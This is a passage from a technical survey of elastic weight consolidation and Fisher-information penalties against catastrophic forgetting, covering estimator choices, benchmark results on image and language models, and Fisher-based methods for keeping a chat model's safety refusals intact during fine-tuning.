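
### The case against the empirical Fisher

The empirical Fisher is computed with the training labels. Kunstner and colleagues point out that, despite its name, it is therefore not a sample estimate of the Fisher, which would need outputs drawn from the model. Many statisticians use "empirical Fisher" for the matrix with real inputs and model-drawn outputs, which machine learning researchers call simply the Fisher. Some papers also drop the word "empirical" when they use the training labels. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026), for example, defines the Fisher information matrix with both inputs and labels drawn from the data.

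The logistic unit from earlier shows how far apart the exact and empirical Fisher values can be. With x = 1 and probability p of outputting 1, its exact value is p(1 − p). If a fraction q of the labels are 1, its empirical value is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

| p | Share of labels that are 1 | Exact Fisher | Empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 90% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.90 | 100% | 0.09 | 0.01 |
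| 0.99 | 100% | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 0.0099 | 0.049 |

The empirical Fisher information equals the true value when labels occur as often as the model predicts. If every label is 1 and the model predicts that label with probability p, the empirical value is too small by a factor of p/(1 − p), which is 9 at p = 0.9 and 99 at p = 0.99. If a few labels contradict a confident model's predictions, the empirical value is too large.

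The usual defence of the empirical Fisher is that it matches the exact Fisher once the model fits the data well. Van de Ven reports that Chaudhry and colleagues recommended it for EWC on these grounds, arguing that the exact version takes too much computation and that a well-trained model's probabilities approach the true label frequencies. The defence applies better to EWC, which computes the Fisher after training on the old task, than to optimisation, which needs the matrix from the first step.

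Kunstner and colleagues reply that a good fit, in the sense required, takes more than reaching a minimum of the loss, because the model must also be able to represent the true probabilities and there must be enough data, relative to the model's size, to find them. A small example shows why the first condition matters. Suppose a logistic unit with a weight of 1.1 receives the inputs 1 and 2 equally often. It predicts an output of 1 with probability 0.75 for the first input and 0.9 for the second. If the true frequencies are 0.95 and 0.8, the slopes from the two inputs cancel and the weight is at the minimum of the loss. The exact Fisher and the true curvature are both 0.27 there, but the empirical Fisher is 0.38. More data would not close the gap, because no single weight can produce both frequencies.

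High accuracy doesn't guarantee agreement either. In Kunstner and colleagues' logistic regression examples, the two matrices agreed for the model that could represent the data, which classified 73% of cases correctly. They disagreed for the models that could not represent it, even though those models classified at least 85% correctly.

A large neural network may be flexible enough to meet the first condition, but then it usually fails the second. It can fit nearly every training label, including ones that are partly random. Each example's gradient is then close to zero, and so is the empirical Fisher, although the curvature of the loss is generally not zero.

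Lim and See (2026) ran into this problem in *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging*. They trained a network to forecast how lithium-ion cells lose capacity, using EWC to train it on three manufacturing batches in turn. When they computed the Fisher after training had converged, the penalty was about a ten-thousandth of the loss on the data and had no effect. They concluded that the Fisher has to be computed before convergence, so they computed it at the tenth pass through the data.

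But the estimator was at fault. Lim and See's loss is a squared error, for which the exact Fisher doesn't shrink as the fit improves. They squared the gradients of the actual errors, averaged over small batches, which do shrink towards zero as the fit improves. They could have got useful values at the anchor by adding random noise to the network's own predictions and using the results as labels. Values from the tenth pass describe a partly trained network with different parameters.

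Noise in the data can also make the empirical Fisher too large. Peire, Li and Schuller (2026), in *Affect and Effect*, used it in EWC to classify emotions from very noisy brain recordings. They note that each diagonal entry is the variance of the parameter's gradient plus the square of the gradient's mean, so an entry may be high because the gradient is consistently large or only because it varies a lot. EWC may then protect parameters that respond to noise. Kunstner and colleagues suggest that this sensitivity to noise may be why the empirical Fisher often works in optimisers, where shortening steps in noisy directions is useful. This would not justify using it to decide which parameters an old task depends on.

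Drawing one label per input from the model gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher and takes the same number of gradient computations as the empirical Fisher. Kunstner and colleagues suspect that people avoid the true Fisher mainly because common software libraries lack a convenient way to compute it.

### Saturation

Even the exact Fisher is small when a model is confident, as in the logistic unit. For a model that chooses between two answers, the margin is the difference between their logits. At a margin of 7, the favoured answer has probability p = 0.9991, and the curvature with respect to the margin is p(1 − p) = 0.00091. A parameter that shifts the margin one for one therefore has a Fisher value of 0.00091, about 1/275 of its value at a margin of zero.

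Now suppose that training on a new task pushes the margin from 7 to −7, so that the model becomes just as confident of the opposite answer. The margin has moved by 14, and the quadratic approximation puts the cost at ½ × 0.00091 × 14² = 0.09. The true KL divergence is about 7, nearly 80 times as much. The table gives the same comparison for other margins:

| Margin before reversal | Probability of old answer | Fisher value | Quadratic cost of reversal | True KL divergence |
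|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.045 | 0.81 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 | 0.33 | 4.9 |
| 7 | 0.9991 | 0.00091 | 0.09 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 0.009 | 10.0 |

The true penalty for reversing an answer grows with the model's confidence. The quadratic penalty also grows at first, but it falls once the margin exceeds about 2.4, so EWC penalises reversing the model's most confident answers the least.

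The Fisher value is correct, but extrapolating from it becomes less accurate as the margin falls further. If the margin falls from 7 to 6.9, the quadratic formula gets the KL divergence right to within about 3%. If it falls to 5.2, the true divergence is twice the estimate.

This can let fine-tuning overwrite a confident answer. Suppose that the new task contains one example labelled with the opposite answer, and that λ is 1. With the exact KL divergence as the penalty, training would stop when the old answer's probability reached about 0.5, a compromise between the two tasks. With the quadratic penalty, it stops at a margin of −4.5, after that probability has fallen from 99.9% to 1%. Stopping at 0.5 would require a λ of about 78. But no single λ suits every parameter, because at 78 a parameter that started with a margin of zero could barely move, and the same new example would shift its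 probability only from 0.5 to 0.494.

Saturation also affects which examples determine the Fisher. Suppose a model has a margin of 7 on 990 inputs and a margin of 0 on the other 10, and a parameter shifts the margin equally on all of them. The 10 zero-margin inputs then account for 73% of the parameter's exact Fisher value. With the empirical Fisher, and correct labels on the other 990, they account for more than 99.9%. The diagonal therefore gives little weight to inputs on which the model is confident, which for a safety-trained chat model may include most of the requests it refuses.

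The empirical Fisher makes saturation much worse because it contains the square of the error. At a margin of 7 with a correct label, it is (1 − p)² = 0.00000083, about 1,100 times smaller than the exact value. Switching to the exact Fisher restores the factor of 1,100, but the penalty for the reversal is still only 0.09.

### Reversing the logits

Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, blame saturation for much of EWC's poor performance. They analyse the last layer of a classifier, where a weight connects a hidden unit with activation h to the logit of class k. If yₖ is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, the weight's importance on one example is

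(pₖ − yₖ)² h²

When the network gives the right class a probability close to 1, (pₖ − yₖ)² is close to zero for every class. This formula uses labels from the data, so it gives the empirical Fisher. Averaging over labels drawn from the model would replace (pₖ − yₖ)² with pₖ(1 − pₖ). If the right class has a probability of 0.999, that changes its term from 0.000001 to about 0.001. Part of the near-zero scoring attributed to the Fisher therefore comes from using the empirical estimator.

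Liu and Chang also examine a version of MAS that measures the sensitivity of the logits instead of the probabilities. It avoids saturation, but it gives high importance to a wrong class with a large negative logit, even though the class's probability is nearly zero and small changes to the logit hardly matter. They call this redundant protection because it restricts new learning for little benefit.

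Their remedy is to change the sign of every logit before the softmax when computing the importance, a step they call logits reversal. They leave the network itself and its training on the new task unchanged apart from the resulting penalty weights. The reversed softmax gives the right class a tiny probability, so the error on it is close to 1 and the gradient is large. For a model with two outputs and a correct label, the three measures of the margin's importance are:

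| Measure | Formula | Margin of 0 | Margin of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical Fisher | (1 − p)² | 0.25 | 0.00000083 |
| Exact Fisher | p(1 − p) | 0.25 | 0.00091 |
| Logits reversal | p² | 0.25 | 0.998 |

With two classes, logits reversal gives full weight to the squared gradient for the wrong answer, whereas the Fisher weights it by that answer's probability, 1 − p. For a confident model, the result is close to the squared slope of the margin. It therefore measures how easily a parameter moves the logits, whether or not the probabilities change. Because this doesn't estimate the model's Fisher, the link to the KL divergence and the Bayesian derivation is lost.

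Logits reversal may still be a better guide to large changes. At a margin of 7, it estimates the KL divergence for a full reversal at 98, about 14 times the true value, and a smaller λ can correct this. It also overestimates the divergence from lowering the margin by 0.1 about a thousandfold, so it penalises many harmless small changes.

With more than two classes, the method can protect weights redundantly, as Liu and Chang say MAS does. If three classes have logits of 7, 0 and −7, and the first is correct, the reversed softmax gives the third class a probability of 0.999. Its weights then get as much importance as those of the correct class. Liu and Chang expect one class to dominate like this only rarely. In their measurements on one class of CIFAR-100 images, the correct class had a total importance of 41.4 in the last layer, and the other four classes shown had between 2.5 and 11.1.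 With ordinary EWC, the correct class had 0.22.

They tested the method on image classification without stored examples of old classes. The network first learned half the classes, then the rest in ten further tasks, and finally chose among all the classes without knowing which task a picture came from. The table gives the final accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs. ImageNet-Subset has 100 classes of photographs, and Tiny-ImageNet has 200.

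| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-Subset | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 11.5 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| Online EWC | 26.4 | 16.1 | 20.0 |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 11.3 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| MAS | 29.1 | 13.7 | 15.3 |
| EWC with logits reversal | 44.9 | 58.9 | 31.4 |

The improvement over EWC was largest on ImageNet-Subset, at 53 percentage points. This set-up favours strong protection, since half the classes belong to the first task. When the classes were divided equally among ten tasks, logits reversal was still the best of these methods, but its gains over EWC were smaller: 18.8 points on CIFAR-100, 24.4 on ImageNet-Subset and 10.0 on Tiny-ImageNet.

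The comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from better relative importance and how much from a stronger penalty. Liu and Chang built their experiments on PyCIL, which squares batch gradients, and their own sample code does the same. Ordinary EWC therefore used an estimator that shrinks the values twice, through cancellation within batches and through the squared error. They report a sweep over λ only for logits reversal, which worked best on CIFAR-100 with λ between 10,000 and 20,000, and they report no results for EWC with the exact Fisher. A much larger λ for ordinary EWC might have closed part of the gap.

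They also trained a model that handles both images and text on four tasks in a row. The second task was to judge whether a statement about a pair of photographs is true. After the last task, accuracy on the second had fallen from 72.9% to 52.1% with ordinary EWC, close to guessing, but only from 72.8% to 66.5% with logits reversal. Both versions reached about the same accuracy on the last task (59.3% and 59.4%), so the extra protection did not hinder learning the new task. Ordinary EWC evidently could have used a stronger penalty here too.

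## How well the penalty prevents forgetting

How well EWC works depends heavily on what the network has to do at test time. In *Three scenarios for continual learning*, van de Ven and Tolias (2019) compared methods on MNIST, split into five tasks of two digits each, in three test settings. In the task-incremental setting, the network is given the pair that a picture comes from and only has to choose between those two digits. In the domain-incremental setting, it has to classify the picture as the first or second digit of its pair without being given the pair. In the class-incremental setting, it has to choose among all ten digits.

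When the network was told which task it faced, EWC scored about 99%, compared with 87% for ordinary training. In the domain-incremental setting, EWC scored 64% and ordinary training 59%. In the class-incremental setting, both scored about 20%, the score of a network that recognises only the last two digits it learned. Replay using images generated by a second network scored about 91% in that setting.

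In a later comparison of Fisher estimators, van de Ven reported accuracies of 99% on the digits, but in the easiest setting, where the model is told which task each example comes from. Liu and Chang tested in the hardest setting, where ordinary EWC did badly.

### Classes that never meet in training

Suppose a network gets new outputs as new digits arrive. After learning 0 and 1, it gives a picture of a 0 a score of 4 for "0" and −3 for "1". It then trains on pictures of 2s and 3s, which raises the scores for "2" and "3". If those scores end up at about 8 on every kind of picture, including 0s, the loss on the new task doesn't increase. The EWC penalty barely increases either, because the old task didn't use the new outputs' weights, so their Fisher values are zero, and the score for "0" is still 7 higher than the score for "1". But the network now classifies a picture of a 0 as "2" or "3".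 If the tester names the old task, the program ignores the new outputs and the answer is right again.

Neither the old task's Fisher information nor the new task's data contains any comparison between a 0 and a 2, so no choice of λ can supply one. Replay provides this comparison by putting old and new digits into the same training batches.

The problem differs slightly if all ten outputs are included from the start. Training on 0s and 1s then also lowers the score for "2" on those pictures, and the exact loss on the old task would keep that score low. But EWC keeps only a quadratic approximation of that loss. If the network already gives "2" a probability near zero on a picture of a 0, the Fisher values for that prediction are also near zero, so the penalty barely protects it.

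Language models resemble this second case. They use one vocabulary throughout and aren't given the training task a prompt belongs to. But prompts from different tasks often look quite different, which gives language models an advantage over the digit network. The scrambled digits of the 2017 experiments had the same advantage, and EWC did well on them without information about which scramble was used.

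### Applying EWC to a language model

Developers rarely publish a language model's training text, so anyone who wants to preserve the model's general abilities has to compute the Fisher information on other text. Public web text is the obvious choice, but it may not exercise some of those abilities, such as arithmetic.

Memory is a problem when all the weights are trainable. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the diagonal Fisher takes up 32 gigabytes at four bytes per value, and a separate anchor takes up another 32. LoRA reduces the total to a few megabytes if the penalty applies only to the adapter's weights (the pair of thin matrices that LoRA trains).

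Applying the EWC penalty to LoRA's adapter parameters instead of the original weights changes what it measures. In the simplest case, an adapter has two numbers, *a* and *b*, and changes one original weight by their product. LoRA starts *b* at zero, which leaves the model unchanged at first, and sets *a* to a random value, say 1. If the original weight has a Fisher value of 1, then by the chain rule the Fisher value is *a*² = 1 for *b* and *b*² = 0 for *a*. With these values, taken at the start of the first fine-tuning run, EWC doesn't penalise changes to *a*. Suppose that training ends at *a* = 3 and *b* = 0.5. The original weight has changed by 1.5, for which the quadratic approximation gives a penalty of ½ × 1.5² = 1.125, but the penalty on *a* and *b* is only ½ × 0.5² = 0.125.

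Computing the Fisher for the original weights and penalising the product avoids this. The original weights are frozen, so the penalty needs no separate anchor, but the Fisher is full-sized again.

A further problem arises if each adapter is merged into the model after its task and replaced with a new one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, point out that the stored Fisher values and anchors then refer to parameters that no longer exist. Their program applies each stored value to the entry in the same row and column of the new adapter, where a change may have a quite different effect. A correct conversion would replace the old importance matrix H with JᵀHJ, where J describes how changes in the new parameters translate into changes in the old ones. JᵀHJ generally isn't diagonal even if H is, so one value per parameter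 can't represent it.

### A sweep of penalty strengths on GPT-2 Large

The clearest recent test of EWC on a language model comes from *Multiplicative Modulation for Adaptation* (2026), a paper about a rival method. Yao, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, on eight kinds of text in turn, including medical abstracts, Wikipedia articles, financial text and novels, with about 200,000 tokens of each. They used LoRA at rank 8 on one weight matrix per layer. After each domain they computed the diagonal Fisher of the LoRA weights from 64 training sequences, and they tried three values of λ.

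Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. The table gives the change in perplexity relative to the model before any of this training, first for each domain immediately after training on it, then for the seven earlier domains at the end of the sequence.

| Method | Just after training on a domain | Earlier domains at the end |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, no penalty | −24.3% | +11.7% |
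| EWC, λ = 1,000 | −24.1% | +3.3% |
| EWC, λ = 10,000 | −21.5% | −5.3% |
| EWC, λ = 100,000 | −14.7% | −11.7% |
| LoRA with replay | −22.4% | −13.7% |
| GAIN-FFN | −17.3% | −13.4% |

Without a penalty, the model ended up worse on the earlier domains than if it had never trained on them. The weakest EWC penalty prevented most of that damage while barely reducing how much the model learned. The two stronger penalties left the model better on the earlier domains than it was at the start.

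Yao and colleagues call the last column "final forgetting", but a negative figure there doesn't mean that the model forgot nothing. At λ = 10,000, the average improvement shrank from 21.5% to 5.3%, so the model lost about three quarters of what it had gained. At λ = 100,000 it lost only about a fifth, but it had gained much less in the first place. (The comparison is approximate, because the first average covers all eight domains and the second only seven.)

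EWC prevented forgetting better than lowering the learning rate did. With no penalty and about a third of the learning rate, LoRA reached −21.5% just after training, the same as with EWC at λ = 10,000. But its earlier domains ended at +14.0%, about 19 points worse than with EWC.

Replay did better still. The researchers kept 16 training sequences from each past domain and used them at every fourth step. The model learned more and forgot less than at either of the two stronger EWC settings. Replay also needed less storage here, about 1 megabyte for all the sequences compared with about 6 megabytes for an anchor and a Fisher value for each of the 737,000 LoRA weights, at four bytes per value. However, privacy or licensing rules may forbid keeping the old examples.

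GAIN-FFN, the method that Yao and colleagues propose, freezes the original weights and learns only factors that scale some of them up or down. It led to more learning and less forgetting than the strongest EWC penalty tested. Weaker EWC penalties led to more learning than GAIN-FFN, but also more forgetting.

The sweep does not show how much the Fisher weights contributed. Yao and colleagues also tried an L2 penalty, which reduced both forgetting and learning, and they describe EWC as producing the same kind of trade-off. Isolating the contribution of the Fisher weights would require comparing EWC with L2 on the same adapter, at settings that learn the new domain equally well. The sweep also covers only GPT-2 Large. Testing EWC on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a larger chat model, would be more informative, because the same LoRA set-up without a penalty made results on the earlier domains 56.9% worse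 there.

Each row of the sweep would support a different conclusion about EWC if it were reported alone. The results at λ = 1,000 would suggest that EWC fails to stop forgetting, and those at λ = 100,000 would suggest that it stops the model from learning. Many comparisons report EWC at only one value of λ.

### A hundred tasks in a row

Zhang and colleagues gave EWC a much harder test. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Base on 100 small tasks in turn, each a set of questions with short answers to memorise. They did this for three datasets: random six-character keys paired with random four-character values, invented facts about fictional things, and real questions that the model had failed to answer in five attempts. After the last task, they asked the model every question from all 100 tasks, without saying which task it came from.

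The table gives the share of correct answers in per cent, averaged over three runs, for methods used on their own:

| Method | Random symbols | Fictional facts | Real questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Online EWC | 1.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 1.3 | 1.8 | 4.7 |
| KL penalty on the new task's inputs | 3.3 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Generative replay | 4.2 | 7.5 | 12.5 |

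A model that retains only the latest task scores 1%, so ordinary fine-tuning retained almost nothing from earlier tasks. Online EWC slowed the forgetting of facts expressed in ordinary language but made no difference with random symbols. On the ten most recent tasks, its accuracy was 25.7% for fictional facts and 35.7% for real questions, about two to three times that of ordinary fine-tuning.

The last two rows both penalise the KL divergence, but on different inputs. The KL penalty uses the new task's questions, as in Learning without Forgetting. Generative replay uses 300 sequences generated by the previous model, which tend to resemble the questions it learned earlier. This comes close to directly penalising the divergence that EWC approximates, and it beat online EWC on all three datasets.

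The comparison was uneven, however. Zhang and colleagues chose among four combinations of settings for replay and two strengths for the KL penalty, but fixed EWC's λ at 1,000. They also rescaled each task's Fisher to the same average and added it to a running total without decay. By the hundredth task, the total was therefore 99 times as large as after the first. The penalty may have been too weak early on, too strong later, or both.

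The accuracy on each task immediately after learning it gives some idea of what a better λ could have achieved. With EWC, this accuracy was still 99.0% for real questions, so the penalty could have been stronger. For fictional facts it had already fallen to 89.2%, compared with 96.0% for ordinary fine-tuning, and a stronger penalty would probably have reduced it further. For random symbols it averaged 86.0% and varied widely between runs.

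The paper is also inconsistent about how the EWC runs used LoRA. Its results list EWC as a method on its own, which would mean that one adapter was kept throughout. But its discussion of failed runs attributes EWC's poor learning to merging the adapter after every task, which would have attached the Fisher values to the wrong parameters.

No method did well alone, but some combinations did much better. Replay with merged adapters answered 16.6%, 32.4% and 48.2% of the questions correctly on the three datasets. Adding Synaptic Intelligence changed these scores to 15.7%, 41.2% and 54.8%. The gains on the last two datasets are no larger than the variation between runs. Across all combinations, however, Synaptic Intelligence added an average of about 6 percentage points on those two datasets and had no detectable effect on random symbols. A weight penalty can therefore add some benefit to replay,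 even when merging misplaces its importance values. These final combinations did not include EWC.

After 100 tasks of fictional facts or real questions, models trained with replay, Synaptic Intelligence and merged adapters averaged about 13% on four tests of mathematics and general knowledge, down from 69.4% before this training. They relied for protection on replayed sequences and on importance values measured during the new training, neither of which properly covered the abilities tested.

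### Training all the weights of larger models

EWC has also been tried without LoRA, with conflicting results. *Elastic Weight Consolidation for Full-Parameter Continual Pre-Training of Gemma2* (Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas, 2025) applied EWC to every parameter of the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 while continuing its pre-training on Lithuanian text. The paper tested the model on seven benchmarks in both English and Lithuanian, and reports that EWC reduced forgetting and may even have helped the model learn Lithuanian.

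Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results in *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning*. They trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on eight tasks in turn, including science questions, meeting summaries and code, with 1,000 examples per task, and repeated this for three task orders. EWC was one of their baselines, trained at the same learning rate as full fine-tuning. They also tested the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to see whether the models kept abilities outside the eight tasks.

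The table averages their results over the twelve combinations of model and task order. The middle column shows the average change in score on earlier tasks, measured from the end of training on each task to the end of the sequence.

| Method | Score on all eight tasks | Change on earlier tasks | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 32.4 | −13.0 | 7.7 |
| EWC | 34.7 | −9.6 | 7.8 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 25.8 | −11.9 | 8.4 |
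| Replay | 39.0 | −1.7 | 4.7 |
| LoRA, no protection | 46.0 | −5.7 | 42.7 |
| SVC | 52.0 | −0.7 | 58.3 |

EWC was only slightly better than full fine-tuning without protection. More than half of its advantage on the earlier tasks came from one task order with Llama-3-8B, where full fine-tuning did exceptionally badly. In the other eleven cases, EWC reduced the average loss by only about 1.6 points. Replay prevented most of the forgetting.

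Neither EWC nor replay preserved the models' mathematical ability. This is expected if the stored examples and Fisher values come only from the eight tasks, because they then contain no information about most of what the models could do before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues treat the original training data as unavailable to every method.

LoRA with no protection against forgetting retained far more mathematical ability than full fine-tuning with EWC. How many weights training can change, and how fast it changes them, can therefore matter more than whether there is a penalty. The table has one EWC result per model and order, so unlike the GPT-2 sweep, it doesn't show the effect of stronger or weaker penalties.

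### What predicts forgetting

SVC, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, also estimates how sensitive the old abilities are to a change in the weights, although it doesn't use the Fisher. It splits each weight matrix into components, each of which responds to one direction in the layer's input and produces one direction in its output. It then trains these directions only for components where a change should help the new task a lot and disturb the old abilities little. (The strength of every component remains trainable.)

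To estimate the disturbance, it runs public text through the model and calculates how much a proposed change Δ would alter the layer's output:

C = Σ_ab Δ_ab (Δ A)_ab

Apart from a constant factor, this is the earlier Kronecker-factored penalty with the identity in place of G, the matrix for the unit slopes. It therefore doesn't account for how much each of the layer's outputs affects the final answer. The text consisted of 30,000 examples, two thirds from the web and one third Python code.

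Wang and colleagues tested this estimate on Llama-3-8B by training equal numbers of components with high, medium or low estimates. After all eight tasks, the models scored 2.7%, 44.1% and 51.4% respectively on GSM8K. The high group also learned the new tasks poorly, so its low score may partly reflect general damage to the model. The medium and low groups learned the new tasks almost equally well, so the 7-point difference between them is better evidence that the estimate predicts forgetting. This difference also suggests that public text can replace the missing training data when calculating the estimate, at least for the ability GSM8K tests.

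Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning on given answers, for the same performance on the new task. The amount of forgetting could be predicted from the KL divergence between the original and the fine-tuned model, measured on the new task's inputs. In experiments with a small network, the KL divergence was a clearly better predictor than several measures of how far the weights had moved, including a distance weighted by the Fisher information.

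The Fisher-weighted distance may have done worse because it relies on an approximation that holds only for small changes in the weights, and a full fine-tuning run can change them too much.

Penalising the KL divergence on the new task's inputs preserved earlier tasks less well than replay in both papers that tested it on language models. A model that has to memorise a new fact must change its output on the question about that fact, so a strong penalty on that change opposes the new training. A low divergence on the new task may be a good sign when there are several ways to learn it, as there are for the tasks in *RL's Razor*. When the new task requires particular new answers, a penalty on the old task's inputs is more suitable, which is what both EWC and generative replay try to provide.

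## Fisher penalties for safety behaviour: the argument and the methods

A company that lets customers fine-tune its chat model could compute the Fisher on examples of refusals and then penalise changes to the parameters with high values. This is EWC with safety training as the old task. The argument for doing so has five premises:

1. A dataset can stand for the safety behaviour.
2. The Fisher on that dataset, computed at the safety-trained model, gives the damage that a parameter change would do to the behaviour.
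3. Only a few directions in parameter space are costly, and the new task doesn't need them.
4. The costs computed before fine-tuning stay valid during it.
5. Whoever fine-tunes the model applies the penalty.

If all five hold, fine-tuning can leave the safety behaviour intact and still reach nearly the same performance on the new task.

### What makes the premises plausible

Developers use datasets to produce safety behaviour, so a dataset is a natural way to represent it. Alssum and colleagues took the version of Llama-2-7B (2023) without safety training and trained it on 10,000 examples. Half were harmful requests paired with refusals, and half were harmless requests that look harmful. A small part of such a dataset can be enough to preserve the behaviour. In one test, a tenth of the customer's examples were harmful, and after ordinary fine-tuning the model gave unsafe answers to 76.7%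 of harmful requests. Replaying 250 safety examples during fine-tuning reduced this to 2.3%, and replaying 50 reduced it to 3.5%.

The KL formula uses the Fisher information on the safety data to estimate how much a small parameter change alters the model's output probabilities on that data. If those probabilities hardly change, the model's refusals will hardly change either, so the estimate also indicates how much fine-tuning could damage safety behaviour.

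The penalty is probably small in most directions, because the Fisher information matrix of a neural network usually has a few large eigenvalues and many near zero. A new task that has nothing to do with safety also seems unlikely to need exactly the heavily penalised directions. If 32 out of 4,096 directions were heavily penalised and the new task moved the parameters in a random direction, on average only 0.8% of the squared length of the move would lie in those 32 directions.

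Customers' training runs are often short, perhaps a few passes through a few thousand examples with LoRA, and the penalty keeps the parameters near the anchor. The formula for small changes may therefore stay accurate throughout training. Finally, companies that keep their weights private run the fine-tuning themselves, so they can add a penalty without the customer's cooperation.

### The ellipsoid of allowed updates

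Batra, Karuturi and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, turn this reasoning into a constraint. They compute a Fisher F_A on data that represents the safety behaviour, and allow only parameter changes δ that satisfy

½ δᵀF_A δ ≤ ε

where ε is the damage one is willing to accept. The allowed changes fill an ellipsoid centred on the safety-trained model. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ, it extends √(2ε/μ) to either side, so it is narrow in sensitive directions and long in insensitive ones.

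The constraint describes the same trade-off as EWC with the full Fisher. In an earlier example, the old task's Fisher values were 10 for u and 0.1 for v, and the new task needed both parameters at 1. With λ = 1, training ended at u = 0.091 and v = 0.909, where the damage to the old task was 0.083. An ellipsoid with ε = 0.083 extends 0.13 along u and 1.29 along v, and the best point it allows is also u = 0.091 and v = 0.909.

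At that point, the loss on the new task is 0.417, whereas without the constraint it would be zero. Batra and colleagues call this unavoidable loss the alignment tax and derive a formula for it. If the new task required only that v be 1, the whole move would do 0.05 of damage, which is within the limit, and the tax would be zero. The tax is therefore small only if the model can learn the new task without moving far in the directions that do the most damage.

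They also derive a quadratic law for how safety behaviour erodes over repeated fine-tuning. If ten customers in turn move the parameters by the same small amount in the same direction, the total move is ten times as long as each one and does a hundred times the damage. Limiting each run separately would not prevent this, so the ellipsoid has to stay centred on the original model.

In experiments with Llama-3-8B on 30 tasks, the damage predicted from the Fisher matched the actual damage with an R² of 0.991, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The reported R² for the diagonal approximation compared with the full Fisher was 0.887. These figures support the claim that the Fisher measures damage, at least for the changes tested. But if the R² comes from a fitted line, it can be high even when every prediction is too low by the same factor, which would matter to anyone choosing ε.

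Batra and colleagues compared their algorithm, FAE, with other methods for making a model forget chosen facts. FAE looks for directions that damage those facts a lot relative to the damage they do to safety behaviour. It beat strong competitors on TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors. This result doesn't show how well the ellipsoid protects refusals while a customer trains the model for something else.

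### How much any restraint achieves

Keeping the parameters closer to their old values usually reduces forgetting, with or without Fisher weights. The simplest way is to average the parameters from before and after fine-tuning, which moves them halfway back. If forgetting grows with the square of the distance moved, halving that distance cuts forgetting to a quarter. If the new task's loss is also quadratic, with its minimum at the fine-tuned parameters, the averaged model keeps three quarters of the improvement.

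The example with Fisher values of 10 and 0.1 shows how much the weights add to this. In the table, I compare averaging with an EWC penalty tuned to give the same loss on the new task.

| Training on the new task | u and v | Loss on the new task | Damage to the old task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 1, 1 | 0 | 5.05 |
| Averaging with the old parameters | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.26 |
| EWC, λ = 0.24 | 0.29, 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.48 |

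EWC reduces the damage by 4.57 compared with unrestrained training. Averaging, which uses no Fisher information, reduces it by 3.79, which is 83% of that reduction. The remaining 0.78 comes from the Fisher weights. As with the GPT-2 sweep, comparing a Fisher penalty only with ordinary fine-tuning can't separate the two contributions.

Kim and colleagues, who greatly reduced unsafe answers by adjusting the training settings, also propose keeping a running average of the parameters during fine-tuning. The average starts at the original model's parameters, so it stays closer to them than the latest fine-tuned parameters do. They report that this preserves safety behaviour without any safety data.

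### AlignGuard-LoRA

Das, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, propose AlignGuard-LoRA, which splits each LoRA update into two parts and penalises them differently. For each adapted layer, they compute an empirical Fisher matrix from a batch of typically 256 examples. They keep the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues until these account for 80% of the sum of the eigenvalues, and 32 eigenvectors are enough in most layers.

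A projection matrix P built from these eigenvectors divides the update ΔW into an "alignment-critical" part, PΔW, and a "task-specific" part, (I − P)ΔW. Training then minimises

L_task + λ_A ‖F^½ PΔW‖² + λ_T ‖H^½ (I − P)ΔW‖² + λ_C C

The term with F is a Fisher penalty like EWC's, limited to the selected directions. The term with H restrains the rest of the update, using a weighting matrix that the user can choose. The collision term C discourages overlap between the two parts. It combines the squared cosine of the angle between them with a sum over the products of their matching entries, which gives large changes more weight.

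The researchers tested the method on Llama 3, though they give its size as 7 billion parameters and Meta never released a Llama 3 model of that size. They measured refusals with DriftCheck, their own set of 5,000 harmless and 5,000 harmful one-line prompts. The original model refused 91.3% of the harmful prompts. After fine-tuning on summarisation, it refused 71.4% with standard LoRA and 92.3% with AlignGuard-LoRA. AlignGuard-LoRA's average score on GLUE, a collection of language tests, was less than 0.4 points below standard LoRA's. Das and colleagues describe the difference in refusals as a 50% reduction in drift, their word for the loss of safety behaviour, although a refusal rate above the original would mean no loss.

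Drift rose by 17.2% when the Fisher term was removed, by 14.8% without the collision term, and by 22% without the split. Elsewhere the paper gives a range of 8–15% for removing individual components. None of these figures isolates the effect of the Fisher weights, because removing the Fisher term leaves the alignment-critical part with no penalty. An equally weighted penalty on that part might have worked just as well.

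Das and colleagues did compare Fisher weights with equal weights in the other penalty, by changing H. Equal weights gave a refusal drift of 13.2% and a GLUE score of 85.1, while a diagonal Fisher gave 7.4% and 86.3. This rare direct comparison favours the Fisher on both measures. However, this penalty applies to the part of the update that is supposed to be irrelevant to safety, and they suggest estimating its Fisher on text unrelated to alignment. If they did so here, the gain can't come from finding the parameters that refusals depend on.

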